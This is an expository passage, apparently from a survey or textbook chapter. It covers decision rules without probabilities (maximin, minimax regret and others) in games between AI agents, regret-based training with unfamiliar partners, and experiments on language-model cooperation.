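Regret isn't the only rule that does well here, however. With p equal to 2, a traveller who gave equal weight to every possible request would choose 96 or 97. The second round also depends on the available options in a way that row adjunction forbids. If the traveller could still ask for 95, the best reply to 96 would yield 97 instead of 96, and the largest regret of asking for 97 would rise from 2 to 3. The five remaining requests would then tie, even though 95 has a regret of 4 and the traveller would never choose it.

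### No-regret learning and partners that react

The word "regret" has another meaning in research on repeated decisions. Minimax regret selects an act before the agent knows the state, and its largest regret may be unavoidable. No-regret learning is a property of a procedure that an agent follows over many rounds while it observes what others do. It measures "external regret", which Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, define in the usual way:

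External regret = the highest total that any single act would have earned against the counterpart's actual moves − the total the agent earned

With a no-regret procedure, the average of this quantity over the rounds approaches zero. Regret can also be a training objective, as in ROTATE, which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

External regret holds the counterpart's past moves fixed, so it ignores how the counterpart would have reacted to different behaviour. "Policy regret" includes those reactions when it compares the agent's total score with what another course of action would have scored. For example, suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against grim trigger, which defects in every round after the agent's first defection. As before, each player scores 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector scores 4. The alternatives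 compared here are always cooperating and always defecting.

| Agent's behaviour | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The defector has no external regret, because defecting was the best reply to each of the counterpart's moves. The cooperator has an external regret of 10, because it could have earned 40 by defecting if the counterpart had kept cooperating. An agent that tries to reduce external regret would therefore learn to defect and earn 17 less than the cooperator.

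Çelikok and colleagues describe an office assistant with a similar problem. The assistant allocates work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints, so the team stops mentioning their constraints. The assistant's allocations may look reasonable if they are judged only by what people now disclose. The external measure leaves out what the team would have told a fairer assistant.

A payoff table whose rows and columns are whole policies already accounts for these reactions, so regret calculated from it is policy regret. But policy regret may be impossible to eliminate. Suppose the counterpart could also follow a reversed grim trigger, cooperating until the agent first cooperates and defecting from then on. Whichever move the agent makes first, one of these two counterparts will defect permanently. Against that counterpart, the agent can then earn at most 1 per round, however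 much it learns, instead of the 3 or 4 it could have earned by starting differently. To guarantee that average policy regret disappears over time, a designer therefore needs to assume some limit on how long a single move can affect the counterpart's behaviour.

### Measuring the partner's loss

All these forms of regret measure only the agent's own loss. Çelikok and colleagues propose a measure for AI assistants, "altruistic regret", which measures the partner's loss instead:

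Altruistic regret = the partner's total payoff in a benchmark equilibrium − the partner's actual total payoff

The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. If there are several, the measure uses the one that is worst for the partner. Suppose a user and an assistant must choose the same form of transport in each of ten rounds. Matching on the train is worth 3 to the user and 2 to the assistant, matching on the plane is worth 2 and 3, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. The benchmark is matching on the plane, which gives the user 2 per round, or 20 in total. If they match on the train twice and on the plane four times, the user gets 14 and the assistant's altruistic regret is 6.

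To keep this figure low, Çelikok and colleagues have the assistant learn from records of people working together. The assistant first imitates them until it discovers what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy that gives the partner a good payoff if the partner plays its best response. This works if the partner adapts well to whatever the assistant does, a condition Çelikok and colleagues express as low external regret. Without that assumption, the partner could punish a single mistake permanently, so the assistant would have to imitate people perfectly throughout the interaction. Even with that assumption, the assistant can need many records. In their bound, the factor that determines how many is multiplied by N² with each extra round of imitation, where N is the number of available actions, so with ten actions it grows a hundredfold per round.

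Altruistic regret suits an assistant whose partner is also its user. Çelikok and colleagues expect that in practical cooperation, what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too. An agent bargaining with a stranger can't rely on this. If it minimised the stranger's loss, it might give away what its user wanted. The measure also depends on the available options. Suppose the user and the assistant could also take a bus, worth 1 to the user and 5 to the assistant if both choose it. This adds an equilibrium that is worse for the user than the other two, but neither of those is better for both players, so the benchmark falls from 2 per round to 1. The assistant could then take the bus with the user every time and have no altruistic regret.

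## When counterparts follow decision rules of their own

In a payoff table, the counterpart's behavior is part of the environment, unknown but independent of the agent's choice. But many counterparts will themselves be agents that apply decision rules to their own payoff tables. How well a rule performs then depends on which rule the counterpart uses and on whether either agent knows the other's rule.

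### A limit on all five rules

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the rule achieves nothing. The table gives the agent's payoffs, followed by the figures that the rules compare.

| Act | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Under the Hurwicz rule, cooperating scores 3α and defecting scores 1 + 3α, so defecting scores higher at every level of optimism α. All five rules select defection because it is better in both states and all five satisfy strong domination. Two agents that use any of these rules get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A rule that selected cooperation here would violate strong domination, the least controversial of Milnor's axioms, so changing the table is more promising than changing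 the rule.

The agents can meet repeatedly, with each option being a whole policy. Suppose they play ten rounds, and the agent chooses between always defecting and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side first defects.

| Policy | Counterpart always cooperates | Counterpart always defects | Counterpart plays grim trigger | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 10 | 13 | 21 | 17 |
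| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | **23** | **10** |

Agents that use insufficient reason or minimax regret now choose grim trigger, and two such agents cooperate in every round. Agents that use maximin, maximax or the Hurwicz rule (for any α) still defect, because defecting has the higher best payoff and the higher worst payoff. The 17 points that a defector loses against grim trigger don't change either of these payoffs.

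Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so the last round is still a problem. A version of grim trigger that always defects in round ten would score 31, 9 and 31, which is never worse than the original. Conitzer and Oesterheld avoid this by letting the game repeat forever, with a payoff worth a fraction γ of the same payoff one round earlier. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and permanent defection is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good once γ reaches 1/3. But endless repetition allows a vast number of other equilibria, including permanent defection, where standard learning algorithms often end up.

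The other way to change the table is to let the counterpart's choice depend on the agent's, even in a single round. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies players who believe that if they changed their strategy, the other player might change too. Suppose the counterpart cooperates unless it detects that the agent is about to defect, and that it detects a planned defection with probability p. Defecting then yields 4 − 3p on average, so cooperating is better if p is above 1/3. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this idea to explain why people often cooperate in such games.

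Strong domination is unsuitable if an agent's choice of act can change its counterpart's act, so Halpern and Pass replace it with "minimax domination", which excludes an act only if its best payoff is below another act's worst. Cooperation's best payoff is 3 and defection's worst is 1, so this test does not exclude cooperation.

An agent under ignorance still has to decide which reactions to list. If we add a column for a counterpart that does whatever the agent does, the payoffs are 3, 0 and 3 for cooperating and 4, 1 and 1 for defecting. The agent now cooperates under minimax regret, is indifferent under insufficient reason, and still defects under the other three rules. If we also add a counterpart that does the opposite of whatever the agent does, the agent defects under all five rules again. Allowing for reactions makes cooperation possible, but the result depends on which reactions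 the modeller chooses to list.

### Trust in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, each agent either trusts the other and works on a joint project or goes alone. The project pays S to each agent if both trust. Going alone pays h, where 0 < h < S, and trusting a counterpart that goes alone pays 0. Trusting is therefore the best reply to a counterpart that trusts, so the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Trusting | Going alone | The agent trusts when |
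|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | h | Never |
| Maximax | S | h | Always |
| Hurwicz | αS | h | α > h/S |
| Insufficient reason | S/2 | h | S > 2h |
| Minimax regret | Regret of h | Regret of S − h | S > 2h |

Insufficient reason and minimax regret have the same threshold because there are only two acts and two states. Trusting is better by S − h if the counterpart trusts and worse by h if it doesn't. An agent that weights the two states equally compares these differences, which are also the maximum regrets of the two acts.

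Game theorists know this threshold from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's work on choosing between equilibria. Mutual trust is always the "payoff-dominant" equilibrium here, the one both players prefer. It is also "risk-dominant" if trusting is the better reply to a counterpart that is equally likely to trust or not, which requires S to exceed 2h. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites work showing that when the two criteria conflict, persistent small shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

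The next table shows what each pair of agents receives when S is 10 and h is 3 or 6, with payoffs listed in the same order as the rules. Insufficient reason leads to the same choices as minimax regret. A Hurwicz agent acts like a maximax agent if α is above h/S and like a maximin agent if α is below it.

| Pair | h = 3 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and maximin | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 3, 0 | 6, 6 |
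| Maximin and maximax | 3, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Minimax regret and minimax regret | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
| Minimax regret and maximax | 10, 10 | 6, 0 |
| Maximax and maximax | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

When h is 3, two maximin agents lose 7 each through mutual caution. Neither has made a mistake by its own standard, because each has secured the highest payoff it could guarantee. They also learn nothing that would change their behaviour, since going alone was the best reply to a counterpart that went alone. When a maximin agent meets a trusting one, its caution also leaves the other agent with 0 instead of 10, a loss that doesn't appear in the maximin agent's table.

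With more agents, the two rules that shared a threshold can lead to different choices. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a stag hunt with four players, in which a player who trusts gets 10 if all four trust and 0 otherwise, and a player who goes alone gets 3. Under minimax regret an agent still trusts, because its largest regret is 3 from trusting and 7 from going alone. Under insufficient reason, the answer depends on how the modeller divides the states. If each combination of the other three players' choices is a state, trusting averages 1.25, because all three trust in only one of the eight. If each state is a number of others who trust, trusting averages 2.5. Trusting beats going alone only if the modeller uses two states, success and failure, which gives it an average of 5.

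Going alone may also give a higher payoff when the counterpart trusts than when it does not. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models on the standard version, in which mutual trust gives each agent 4, trusting a counterpart that goes alone gives 0, and going alone gives 3 if the counterpart trusts and 2 if it does not. Maximin, insufficient reason and minimax regret all go alone here, and a Hurwicz agent trusts only if α is above 2/3. A model that goes alone in this test is therefore not necessarily a pessimist.

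### Reasoning about the other side's rule

An agent that knows its counterpart's rule may be able to predict the counterpart's choice. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 and 3, a maximin agent that knows its counterpart follows minimax regret can delete the column in which the counterpart goes alone. Trusting then has a security level of 10, so the maximin agent trusts too.

This reasoning fails if the counterpart has also deleted columns. In *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance*, Guarino and Ziegler (2022) analyse players who each consider some set of the other's acts possible, and who know that both are optimists (maximax) or that both are pessimists (maximin). An optimist in the stag hunt trusts if it thinks the other might trust, but goes alone if it is certain that the other will. Both acts therefore remain possible when two players know that they are both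 optimists, or both pessimists. To predict what the counterpart will do, an agent needs to know which acts the counterpart considers possible as well as its attitude.

Guarino and Ziegler prove that optimism never leaves more acts open than pessimism does, and can leave fewer. In their main example, two players have three acts each. Shared optimism leaves each player one act, while shared pessimism leaves one player three acts and the other two.

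Nehama finds a more extreme case in which pessimism predicts little. Two people on a street want to meet at one of four locations, and neither knows where the other lives. If the first goes to whichever end of the street is nearer home, the second might fail to meet the first at any location, so all four have the same worst payoff. A maximin player is therefore indifferent, even between a location where they might meet and one where they certainly won't. If each player could live at any of the four locations, more than 96% of all combinations of plans are equilibria by Nehama's formula. When Nehama breaks ties by the best payoff, the second person goes to one of the two ends.

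A message from one agent can narrow the possibilities another has to consider, if the recipient believes it. El Mir and colleagues cite earlier work in which letting language models broadcast a single word before choosing raised cooperation in the four-player stag hunt from 0% to 96.7%. But an agent that intends to act alone could send the same word as one that intends to cooperate.

### Choosing an attitude before the game

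If a player's optimism affects how others treat it, the player has a reason to choose how optimistic to be. *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Lee and Walrand, 2009) studies this choice with a two-stage model. The players first choose to be optimists or pessimists, then play the game knowing each other's attitude.

Their main example is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm knows its own cost per item but only the range of its rival's cost. An optimistic firm expects the lowest output any possible rival would choose, because low output keeps the price up, and a pessimistic firm expects the highest.

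Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, possible costs run from 0 to 30, and both firms in fact have a cost of 10. A firm with cost c that expects its rival to produce q maximises its profit by producing (100 − q − c)/2. If both firms are optimists, each expects its rival to produce what a firm with cost 30 would. That output satisfies q = (100 − q − 30)/2, so q is 23.3, and each firm actually produces 33.3. If both are pessimists, each expects its rival to produce what a firm with no costs would, which is 33.3, and actually produces 28.3. The same method gives the outputs when the attitudes differ, and the table shows the first firm's profit.

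| First firm | Rival is an optimist | Rival is a pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 778 | 1,086 |
| Pessimist | 661 | 944 |

Two pessimistic firms earn 944 each, while two optimistic firms earn 778 each. But each firm earns more as an optimist whatever its rival's attitude, so both choose optimism. This makes the choice of attitude a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lee and Walrand prove that the same result holds whenever the two firms have the same range of possible costs and those costs are low enough. Costs are low enough if the highest possible cost is at most a third of the price at which nobody buys, or at most twice the lowest possible cost. Even without this condition, at least one of two pessimists would gain by switching to optimism, so mutual pessimism is never an equilibrium.

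A designer who used maximin to choose an attitude would also choose optimism, since its worst profit is 778 and pessimism's is 661. Lee and Walrand show that full optimism has the best guarantee of any attitude whenever no possible cost exceeds a quarter of the price at which nobody buys. A designer using maximin can therefore choose optimism as a policy, even though an agent using maximin to set its own output would be cautious about its rival's.

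Optimism raises profit here because the rival knows about it. When one of two pessimists becomes an optimist, it raises its output by 10, and the rival cuts its own by 5 to keep the price from falling too far. If the switch were secret, the rival would still produce 28.3. The optimist would produce 35.8 and earn 926, less than the 944 it earned as a pessimist, because its forecast would be no more accurate than before and the rival would not cut output in response.

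Lee and Walrand also prove a more general theorem, that pessimism cannot be a dominant attitude in a certain class of symmetric games. An attitude is dominant if it does at least as well as the alternative whatever the other player's attitude and private information. The theorem has three conditions:

- The players have the same payoff function and the same range of possible types (in the Cournot game, a type is a cost).
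- Each player's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the other's action increases.
- Each player has a single best reply, which moves steadily in one direction as the other's action increases and as its own type increases.

The proof uses a case with two optimists, A and B, in which B has the type most favourable to A. A's forecast is then correct, so A makes the best reply. If A had been a pessimist, it would have replied to the wrong action, and B would have responded in a way that was worse for A. Pessimism therefore does worse in at least this case, so it isn't dominant.

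This result does not show that optimism is dominant, or even better in most cases. It also does not cover the stag hunt, where the players have two acts and no private types. Lee and Walrand's players also know much more than an agent that meets a stranger, because they know how the other player chooses and are unsure only of its type.

### When shared optimism helps

Optimism hurts the two firms because their outputs are "strategic substitutes", meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best reply is to produce less. In the stag hunt, the acts are "strategic complements", because one agent's trust gives the other a reason to trust.

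In *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, Heifetz and Spiegel (2001) use one model to compare efforts that are substitutes with efforts that are complements. A player who chooses effort x while the other chooses y receives (A − by − x)x, so efforts are substitutes if b is positive and complements if b is negative. Optimists in this model overestimate the return on their own effort instead of expecting the best from others, but this too makes them do more. The more successful types spread through the population, and Heifetz and Spiegel calculate how much optimism remains in the end.

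With A at 100 and b at 1, players end up overestimating A by 20% and earn 800 each, while two realists would earn 1,111 each. With b at −1, they overestimate A by 100% and earn 20,000 each, while two realists would earn 10,000 each. Optimism develops in both cases because it gives each player an individual advantage, but sharing it makes the players better off only with complements, as in the second case.

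Heifetz and Spiegel find that pessimism rather than optimism emerges if efforts are complements but each player's effort harms the other, or if efforts are substitutes and each player's effort helps the other. In both cases, the other player reacts to an optimist in a way that hurts the optimist. A designer therefore has to know both how a counterpart will react and whether that reaction will help the designer's agent.

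The result also changes if agents compete to earn more than each other. *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance* (Schipper, 2020) calls an attitude stable if an agent that has it never earns less than a lone deviator in the same group. With some qualifications, it finds that optimism is stable when actions are substitutes and maximin is stable when they are complements. In the stag hunt, where actions are complements, a maximin agent that meets a trusting one earns 3 and the trusting agent earns 0. Maximin succeeds by this standard, although two trusting agents would earn 10 each.

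Anyone who selects agents by comparing their scores in direct encounters applies a similar standard. Schipper notes the same danger for companies whose investors can see only which firm earned more. A buyer who watched the two agents in the stag hunt would conclude that the maximin agent was better, and if every buyer chose it, every pair would earn 3 each.

In bargaining, shared optimism is worst of all. Suppose two agents each demand a whole number from 0 to 100. Each gets its demand if the total is at most 100, and nothing otherwise. A maximax agent demands 100, so two of them get nothing. Maximin gives no guidance, because every demand could yield 0. Insufficient reason and minimax regret both allow 50 or 51, but two agents that both demand 51 get nothing. Halpern and Pass solve this by applying minimax regret again to the two remaining demands. This selects 50, which has no regret against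 either demand, while 51 loses 50 against a counterpart that demands 50.

### Rules that others can detect

A counterpart that recognises an agent's rule can use it to predict the agent. In the stag hunt this helps both sides, since a counterpart that knows the agent will hunt the stag can safely do the same. In Chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge, it helps only the counterpart. A maximin agent always swerves, so a driver who knows its rule drives straight and gets a payoff of 1, while the agent gets −1.

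A maximax agent never swerves, so a counterpart that can detect its rule will give way. But if two designers both install maximax for this reason, their agents collide and get −10 each. The designers therefore face the same choice that the drivers faced.

Counterparts that gain by defecting can exploit an agent known to cooperate unconditionally. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program, designed by Oesterheld, that others can rely on but can't exploit much. It cooperates 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent's program and copies what that program does. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate and get 3 each. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program averages 0.99, just 0.01 less than if it had always defected too, and the defector averages only 1.03. But Oesterheld's program needs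 access to its opponent's code, which agents from different companies may not have.

Without such access, an agent can respond to what the other side has done. El Mir and colleagues tested this by having one of four language-model agents announce that it would trust and then go alone in each of five rounds. The other three trusted 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. In the main group of open-weight models, those that usually stopped trusting for good after a betrayal averaged a payoff of 2.42 per round, while those that usually didn't averaged 0.45. Persistent trust could not have restored cooperation, because the project needed all four agents. The saboteur didn't gain from the others' trust either, since going alone yields a payoff of 3 whatever they do.

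Many current agents may barely react to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a possible shared loss. Most contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and contributing could not raise their own payoff. Others can rely on such agents in a shared task but can also exploit them. For an agent that meets one, treating it as part of nature is a reasonable approximation.

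Greater capability alone will not solve these problems. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Oesterheld points out that an agent can be very good at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium, because in an equilibrium each agent is already making its best reply to the others. He expects AI systems that meet for the first time to be harder to predict than people, who share conventions such as which side to pass on. But he thinks AI systems could make more credible commitments, since their designers can change their goals or code.

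A designer who installs one rule in many agents should therefore test it against copies of itself, against other common rules, and against a counterpart that knows the rule. In the stag hunt, maximin does poorly against copies of itself, and in Chicken it does poorly against a counterpart that knows the rule. The designer should also consider people outside the encounter. In the Cournot example, two pessimistic firms earn more than two optimistic ones partly because their customers pay 43.3 per item instead of 33.3. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that cooperation between pricing algorithms can amount to collusion, so a regulator should not always want a rule that helps agents cooperate.

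## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

A designer can build a decision rule into an agent through training, even if the agent never sees a payoff table. Training the agent with every partner equally often builds in the principle of insufficient reason. Villin and colleagues compared this method with training for maximin and for minimax regret, using the same training partners for all three. They then paired the trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

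### Shifting practice towards the worst partners

The method extends minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning, which Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and others introduced in 2023 for a single agent in an unknown environment. The agent maximises its average payoff under a set of weights, as a Bayesian agent would, but the weights are the worst possible ones for that agent. Villin and colleagues apply the weights to partners. Training starts with a random policy and equal weights, and then repeats three steps:

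1. Measure the payoff U(π, s) of the current policy π with each partner s.
2. Change each partner's weight. For maximin, subtract η × U(π, s). For minimax regret, add η × Regret(π, s). Then correct the weights so that none is negative and they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its average payoff under the new weights.

Here η sets the size of each change in the weights. The weights move towards the partners with whom the policy earns least or, in the regret version, falls furthest short of what it could have earned. For any fixed policy, the worst possible weighting puts all the weight on its worst partner, so the policy's average payoff under that weighting is its security level.

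The policy and the weights have to change together, because a best reply to the final weights may guarantee very little. In the booking-format example, the worst weights are 1/2 on each format. Against those weights, always sending format A does as well as the coin toss, but it guarantees nothing.

The regret version requires more computation because finding the best achievable payoff with each partner usually takes a separate training run. The maximin version can run into the triviality problem, so Villin and colleagues assume that the agent's behavior makes some difference with every partner.

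### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The first experiment was small enough for exact calculation. Two players meet for three rounds. In each round they get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The nine training partners are:

- one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that moves at random;
- two that copy the agent's last move (tit-for-tat) and two that do the opposite of it, with one of each pair opening with cooperation and the other with defection;
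- grim trigger, and its mirror image, which defects until the agent cooperates.

The agent may also meet a copy of itself. The 512 test partners are random variations on the training partners.

| Training | Average, training partners | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average, test partners | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | **3.00** | 9.00 | **8.34** | **3.00** | 9.00 |
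| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | **3.79** | 7.96 | 2.78 | **4.35** |
| Equal weights | **8.54** | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

With the training partners, each of the three rules does best on the measure it optimises. The maximin policy has the best guarantee, but its largest regret is higher than that of a policy that moves at random (5.50).

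This regret arises when the policy meets a copy of itself. A policy can get at most 3 against the partner that always defects, and only by defecting in every round. Two copies of such a policy therefore both open with defection. Each then sees what it would see from the constant defector, so both keep defecting and get 3 each, when cooperation would have given them 12 each. As long as the agent may meet a copy of itself, no other policy in this game can have the same worst payoff and a smaller largest regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. The minimax regret policy gives up 0.74 of the guaranteed payoff and more than halves the largest regret.

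The maximin policy also never learns how to act with a cooperative partner. The weights move to the constant defector, so the policy stops meeting cooperators, and its behaviour after a partner cooperates stays roughly as it was before training. The trained policy fails admissibility because maximin rewards only improvements to the worst payoff, and doing better with cooperators would not raise it.

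Maximin has the highest average on the test partners. Its average rises from 7.69 in training to 8.34 in the test, mostly because a copy of the agent is one of ten equally weighted encounters in training but one of 513 in the test. Without the copy, maximin's training average would be 8.21. Equally weighted averages depend on how the states are divided, both when evaluating a rule and when making a decision.

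### Cooking with strangers

The second experiment used Collaborative Cooking, in which two cooks fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and both get 20 points for every delivery. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners that differed in how much they valued the other cook's rewards and how risk-averse they were. They then trained ten test partners the same way, but with a different random seed. Every method was trained for 40 million steps. The results combine two kitchen layouts and are averaged over three runs.

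| Training | Average, training partners | Worst payoff | Average, test partners | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | **266.9** | **225.3** | **195.7** | **66.0** | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | **248.2** |
| Equal weights | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself only | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

With test partners, the worst payoffs under maximin and minimax regret are about twice the worst payoff under equal weights. The gap of 0.9 between maximin and minimax regret is too small to separate them, since their standard errors are 6.8 and 16.0. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did worst, probably because they relied on habits that unfamiliar partners did not share.

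More surprisingly, equal weighting has a lower average than both cautious rules, even though it maximises the average over the training partners and so should in theory lead there. Villin and colleagues think the cautious rules' shifting weights work like a curriculum, directing practice to wherever the policy is weakest and so leading it to explore more. Under equal weights, the policy made no progress with at least one partner in one of the kitchens. They suggest that the regret version trails maximin because its estimates of the best achievable payoffs were too rough. On a third set of partners, taken from a public benchmark, even maximin's largest regret was lower than the regret version's, at 118.0 against 187.1.

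Maximin's lead on average is therefore evidence about how fast agents learn with a limited budget, but only weak evidence about which fully trained policy is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where calculation was exact, equal weights had the highest training average, as theory predicts.

Two features of the cooking experiment also favoured maximin. Training kept a 5% chance of drawing a partner at random, so the policy continued to practise with the easier ones. Every partner also had some incentive to get soup made, so practising with even a clumsy or selfish cook taught the agent something about cooking with others, whereas practising with a constant defector teaches an agent only to defect.

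### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantees cover the training partners, and Villin and colleagues extend them to partners that behave similarly. To measure the distance between two partners, add up the differences between their action probabilities in each situation and take the largest total. A partner that always cooperates and one that cooperates 75% of the time are at a distance of 0.5. Suppose every partner the agent might meet is within a distance ε of some training partner. The worst payoff is then lower than the worst training payoff by less than

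ε × T² × r / 2,

where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single round. The largest regret rises by less than twice this amount.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and r is 5, so the bound is 11.25. This lowers the maximin policy's guarantee from 3 to −8.25, which is useless because nobody can score below 0 in this game. To limit the possible loss to 1, the designer would need every partner's probabilities to stay within about two percentage points of a training partner's. The bound also grows with the square of the number of rounds, so the guarantee is even weaker in a long task such as cooking.

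Results with the test partners were much better than the bound. Minimax regret's worst payoff rose from 2.26 to 2.78, probably because a constant defector with some random variation occasionally cooperates. But in the kitchens, maximin's worst payoff fell from 225.3 to 66.0, even though the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners. A designer cannot assume that a guarantee over the training pool will hold for a second pool.

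The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent's average payoff will be better than its worst, because all the partners it meets might resemble its worst training partner.

### Generating partners instead of weighting them

Villin and colleagues change only the weights on a fixed pool of partners. A designer can also generate new partners during training, and regret is a natural way to choose them. Dennis and colleagues had already used regret to generate training environments in PAIRED (2020). PAIRED's generator looks for environments in which the learner falls furthest short of a second agent. An unsolvable maze would defeat both agents, so it creates no regret and the generator earns no reward for producing it.

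Regret gives less protection with partners. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a game in which both sides receive the same payoff.

| Agent's act | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate plays X, the agent gets 5 whatever it does and has no regret. If the teammate plays Y, the agent could get 1 by playing A, so its regret is 1 − p when it plays A with probability p. A teammate trained to maximise the agent's regret therefore sabotages the task by playing Y, and the pair gets at most 1 instead of 5.

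Wang and colleagues fix this by also rewarding the teammate for competence, adding λ times the payoff that the teammate achieves with its own best partner. In the example, X then scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so the teammate prefers X for any λ above 1/4.

This is still not enough when the game has several moves, because a teammate can work perfectly with its best partner and sabotage everyone else. Wang and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds. Either side can choose an act that lowers both scores by 1 and ends the game. Without a reward for competence, teammates trained on regret from the opening position chose this act almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Even with λ at 5, the average probability of sabotage was 21%.

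ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from every situation that arises in training, including those the learner reaches with the teammate. A teammate then loses reward if it becomes useless as soon as the learner does something unexpected. Sabotage disappeared when competence in the situations the learner reaches had a weight of 3.

ROTATE alternates between generating a teammate that exposes the learner's weaknesses and training the learner with all the teammates generated so far, drawn equally often. It uses regret to choose which partners to add to the pool and the principle of insufficient reason to weight them. Wang and colleagues do not give more weight to the partners with the highest regret, because training cannot remove all of it. Suppose two agents succeed only if they pick up different objects, and one possible partner always takes the first object while another always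 takes the second. An agent that must choose before seeing its partner's move will fail with one of them at least half the time, and any improvement from practising more with that partner will make it fail more often with the other.

The comparison covered six tasks, a foraging game and five cooking layouts, each with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates. The table shows three of the tasks. For each, the first figure is the average result, given as the percentage of food collected in foraging or as points in cooking. The second is the result with the worst teammate, as a share of the best estimated result with that teammate.

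| Method | Foraging | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | **89.5%**, **0.79** | **107.0**, **0.47** | 251.7, 0.56 |
| Equal weights on a fixed pool (FCP) | 77.9%, 0.62 | 83.1, 0.37 | 181.6, 0.40 |
| PAIRED, adapted to teammates | 63.8%, 0.53 | 50.5, 0.26 | 186.2, 0.40 |
| Minimax Return | 19.0%, 0.15 | 36.3, 0.16 | **258.6**, **0.64** |

ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. Minimax Return, which generates teammates that minimize the learner's payoff, led on the sixth, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. It came last in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where neither side achieves much without the other's help.

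Minimax Return is a form of maximin, and its results appear to contradict those of Villin and colleagues because the two methods count different partners as possible. Villin and colleagues' adversary could only reweight ten cooks who all wanted soup, while the generator in Minimax Return can invent a teammate that refuses to help. An agent trained with such a teammate learns to rely on itself but learns nothing about coordination. The resulting agents did poorly even by maximin's standard, since their worst results in foraging and Forced Coordination were the lowest in the table.

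When paired with models trained to imitate human players, ROTATE scored between 61% and 87% of what two such models achieve together, and no other method did significantly better in any kitchen. Minimax Return fell to 25% in Forced Coordination. In one kitchen, the best results with strangers came from placing intermediate weights on the generated teammates' competence, rather than making them as helpful as possible.

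Wang and colleagues assume that real teammates act in good faith, and they test only with competent teammates. Their results therefore support regret-based training for partners who want the task to succeed, but do not show how a ROTATE agent would perform with an obstructive partner like the one in the trip example. ROTATE is designed to keep such partners out of training.

### What language models do without probabilities

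Developers seldom train language-model agents to follow any of the five rules, so researchers have to infer from an agent's behaviour which rule it follows, if any. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly by giving language models a table of payoffs without probabilities and comparing their choices with all five rules.

The nearest experiment, in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), tested models for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown odds. The models chose between two urns like Sinn's, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown ratio. Most picked the urn with known odds nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

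Suppose red wins a prize worth 1. The known urn is worth 1/2, and the unknown urn is worth anything from 0 to 1. Maximin selects the known urn, and so does the Hurwicz rule if α is below 1/2. Maximax selects the unknown urn. Insufficient reason is indifferent, and so is minimax regret, because either choice can fall short by at most 1/2. If the model may also choose which colour to bet on, minimax regret selects the known urn, because a bet on the wrong colour in the unknown urn could fall short by the full 1. The result counts against maximax and a high α, but it doesn't distinguish maximin from a mildly pessimistic Hurwicz rule, or from a rule that is indifferent and breaks ties in favour of the familiar.

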